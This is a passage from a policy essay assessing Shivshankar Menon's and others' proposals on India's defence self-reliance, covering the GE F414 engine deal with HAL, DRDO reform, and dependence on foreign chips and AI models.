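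He did not expect it to release everything. American safeguards, he thought, would keep India dependent in the long run by withholding core technology such as the materials in turbine blades. Those blades have to survive extreme heat, and the more heat they can stand, the more thrust an engine can develop. He also pointed out that the F414 was over thirty years old and that most American fighters used more advanced engines. This makes the deal a weaker test than his headline suggests, since an old engine costs Washington less to share. (He also placed the arms-export rules under the US Commerce Department, when in fact the State Department runs them.)

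Writing alone, Menon assumed that Washington would want something in return for the arms deal that neither side would announce. He mentioned an American think tank's suggestion of closer cooperation on India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands, which lie near the Strait of Malacca. He concluded that, in keeping with strategic autonomy, India would "sit in the same tent" as others where interests coincide but would not join a military bloc.

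### What GE promised and what it has delivered

GE Aerospace (2023) announced a memorandum with Hindustan Aeronautics Limited on 22 June 2023, during Modi's visit to the United States. The memorandum covered the "potential joint production" of F414 engines in India and built on GE's earlier commitment to supply 99 engines for the Tejas Mk2. GE was still seeking export authorisation for the joint production.

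In a second column, written after the visit, Menon called the deal transactional and welcomed it as a way to depend less on Russia. The media reported that GE would transfer 80 percent of the technology, including twelve key technologies, and he found the list impressive. But nobody had said what was in the other 20 percent, and Menon wrote that "the enemy of self-reliance lies there".

He was right to distrust the figure. A share of an engine's technology could mean a share of its parts, its value or its manufacturing processes, but none of them measures how much India could do alone. If the missing fifth includes the turbine blades, HAL could make most of the components and still need GE to build an engine.

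The American government moved fairly quickly. In September 2023, Modi and President Biden said in a joint statement that the required notification of Congress was complete and that GE and HAL could negotiate. The companies took until April 2026 to reach an agreement "on technical matters", as GE described it in a statement carried by The Tribune's *GE Aerospace, HAL make significant progress regarding co-production of F414 jet engines*. The statement did not give the percentage of technology to be transferred, but News Arena's *India, US seal jet engine tech transfer deal* (2026) cites unnamed officials as saying that India will get nearly 80 percent of the manufacturing technology and intellectual property. The officials expected to sign a commercial contract later in the year, but no signing appears to have been reported since.

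Another dispute followed in June over the complete engines India would buy for the AMCA prototypes. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India's 5th Generation Fighter Jet Programme Hits Roadblock* (2026), India had expected to pay 700 to 800 million rupees for each engine, but GE now wanted more than 2 billion. A handful of prototype engines may cost more apiece than those from a long production run, but one would also expect a threefold increase from a seller whose customer has no other supplier. In August, Pasricha still expected the first AMCAs to fly with the F414.

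The F414 engine deal tentatively passes Menon's test. Talks continued despite the American tariffs of August 2025, the worst dispute between the two countries in years, so some officials in Washington still thought the deal worthwhile. But after more than three years India has no F414 production line, and Menon's prediction about the withheld fifth of the technology still stands.

### Karnad's noose

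Bharat Karnad, who also attacked Menon's proposal on nuclear launch, had rejected the whole idea four months before the deal in *ICET — another stillborn Initiative, and GE 414 — a noose?* He argued that if India built its fighters around the F414, Washington could hold India's entire aviation industry hostage. He expected iCET to achieve as little as the 2012 initiative. American export rules, he wrote, would always give Washington an excuse to deliver late or not at all, while the promise of reform kept India hoping.

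Karnad wanted India to finish its own Kaveri engine, with or without foreign help, through the kind of concentrated "technology mission" that had produced its Agni ballistic missiles. Replying to his post, retired vice admiral Raman Puri said the DRDO, India's state body for military research, had pushed to develop the Kaveri with French help more than a decade earlier, but a committee under an air force officer had blocked it.

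Washington has not so far used India's dependence on American engines against it. GE's slow production, rather than a US government decision, seems to account for most of the trouble with the F404, and GE itself set the higher price for the F414. But Karnad's claim was about what Washington could do, and the tariffs over Russian oil showed that it will put economic pressure on India over an unrelated policy. GE's price also suggests that a supplier can exploit a captive customer without any instruction from its government.

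Karnad's alternative is the weaker half of his argument. India has tried for decades to build an engine good enough for a frontline fighter and has failed. Business Standard's *An unfinished mission* (2026) notes that China managed it only in the latter part of the last decade, after spending enormous sums and stealing what it could; an American court sentenced one Chinese intelligence officer to 20 years for trying to take secrets from GE. V. Siddhartha, a former science adviser to the defence minister, replied to Karnad that only the French would agree to help with the Kaveri, and only if their company got a majority stake in the venture. India has too few squadrons today to wait for the Kaveri, so it has to buy engines and learn to build them at the same time, which is what Menon's position amounts to.

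### Making Indian research and industry deliver

Menon sees the greatest risk of failure in the learning. He writes in his second column that political leaders must supervise the results of deals after signing them.

The 2021 report has the fuller plan. For decades India had been the world's second-largest arms importer, which Aiyar and colleagues took as a sign of the DRDO's failure. They thought it spent most of its effort on systems integration, fitting together components that already exist, when it should work on technologies that are hard or very expensive to buy abroad. They proposed splitting it into a board and a renamed research agency. The board, under the DRDO's secretary in the defence ministry, would turn military strategy into research priorities and allocate the money. The agency's chief executive would answer to the board and could come from a private company. The agency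 would have divisions for fields such as metallurgy, electronics, robotics and AI.

Menon's 2023 version differs in that he wanted the divisions to compete. India would have two aero-engine groups instead of one, each working with a different company on its own prototype. He would also advertise all key posts to outsiders and hand over simple products, such as special rations and clothing, to other makers. He expected resistance inside the DRDO that only politicians could overcome.

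Competition might well cure complacency, but it could also split a small pool of engine specialists between two teams, leaving both too weak. India has yet to show that it can staff one successful fighter-engine programme. Rival teams would make more sense if each had a foreign partner that brought its own experts. The contest between Rolls-Royce and Safran gives India a chance to try this.

The 2021 group blamed problems in defence production on a conflict of interest. The government department responsible for defence production also protects the state-owned factories, so private firms mostly become their subcontractors. The group wanted to turn some state units into corporations, let private managers run others, and allow strong private firms to build whole weapons systems. In the F414 deal, however, GE's partner is the state-owned HAL, and Menon wrote that the public sector had "won this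 round". He doubted that HAL would work fast enough and suggested putting an air marshal in charge to change how it works.

HAL's record since then supports him. Late engines were the main cause of the Tejas delay, but Javaria Rana also reports trouble fitting the aircraft's Israeli radar, and the defence ministry has considered penalising HAL. As more engines arrive, HAL will be less able to blame delays on engine supply.

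The group proposed that India gain foreign know-how by attracting manufacturers. Purchases from other governments are quick, it wrote, but bring little technology. A company that builds its products in India has to train Indian workers and suppliers. In 2020 India had eased its rules to let foreign investors own up to 74 percent of a defence firm without special approval, and the group thought the results would take at least five years. Those five years have passed, and in August 2026 Rolls-Royce and the Indian conglomerate Reliance announced a "strategic intent" to develop and build a fighter engine together. This is the kind of partnership the group had in mind, though it is still only an intention.

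The plan includes AI because civilian companies lead in it. The group called for a deeper fusion of civilian and military work so that the armed forces could adopt AI, machine learning and quantum computing developed for other purposes. It did not say which military uses should come first or how secretive defence laboratories would work with start-ups.

### AI, data and chips

The report's chapter on the information age is a collective work and, unlike the chapter on hard power, contains nothing that points to Menon in particular. He has written little about chips, and the Takshashila Institution's semiconductor proposals are his colleagues' work.

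In that chapter Aiyar and colleagues predicted that the internet would divide, with China building a zone that runs on its own equipment, platforms and rules. They argued that India should stay out of that zone, bar Chinese-linked suppliers from the core networks of telecom operators, banks, government and research institutions, and keep Chinese investors from holding large stakes in sensitive sectors.

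But they also called technological self-reliance "a chimera" and instead proposed "resilient inter-dependence", including more trade and investment with both China and the Quad countries. This can be reconciled with Menon's praise of self-reliance in 2023 if India makes only what others refuse to sell and buys the rest from several sources.

The group said India should use its large market, its digital public services and the data its people generate as leverage to avoid depending too heavily on its friends. It also said India should require open standards and favour open-source software in government purchases. The group preferred these measures, along with competition and privacy laws, to rules that force companies to store data in India.

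The chapter says little about chips. It mentions semiconductor design as skilled work that could move to India, and the authors hope that India will attract manufacturers leaving China. The chapter lists only deep computing, cognitive sciences and genomics as fundamental technologies. It has no plan for getting advanced chips if the United States restricts them, although the authors knew that semiconductors were part of what they called the "tech war".

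That problem arose in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It exempted 18 close partners, but not India. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before it took effect, so India lost nothing, but iCET had plainly not made India one of the United States' closest partners.

In February 2025 the Trump administration replaced iCET with an initiative called TRUST, under which chip cooperation has continued. The partnership's most visible product is a plant in Gujarat that the American company Micron built to package and test memory chips. The plant brings jobs and experience, but the difficult step of fabricating the chips happens elsewhere, much as HAL would assemble F414s while GE kept the hardest parts.

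The United States launched Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI, in December 2025 without India. It admitted India the following February, as the two governments were settling their tariff dispute. The timing suggests that admission depended on politics, though India's small role in chipmaking may also explain why it was not a founder. Membership fits the 2021 group's idea of working within "bubbles of trust", but it would be harder to reconcile with their hope for more trade with China if members began to coordinate restrictions on Chinese firms.

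A foreign supplier can cut off AI models faster than engines or chips. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode. An Indian company that had built its product on either model would have lost access to it for nearly three weeks, even though India was not the target. An air force can stockpile spare parts and keep flying for a while after a supplier stops deliveries, but users of a model that runs on the supplier's computers lose it as soon as the supplier cuts off access.

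The group's safeguards help here. A company can switch between competing AI models far more easily than HAL can change an engine, if it has already tested a second model. But competition among American suppliers is not enough, because the US government can restrict them all. The group's preference for open-source software suggests a stronger protection, which is to use models that India can download and run on its own machines. No supplier can recall these models. Some of the best known, such as DeepSeek's, are Chinese, and the group wanted to keep Chinese suppliers out of India's core networks. India could inspect a Chinese model and run it offline, or it could train its own, but training would again require imported chips.
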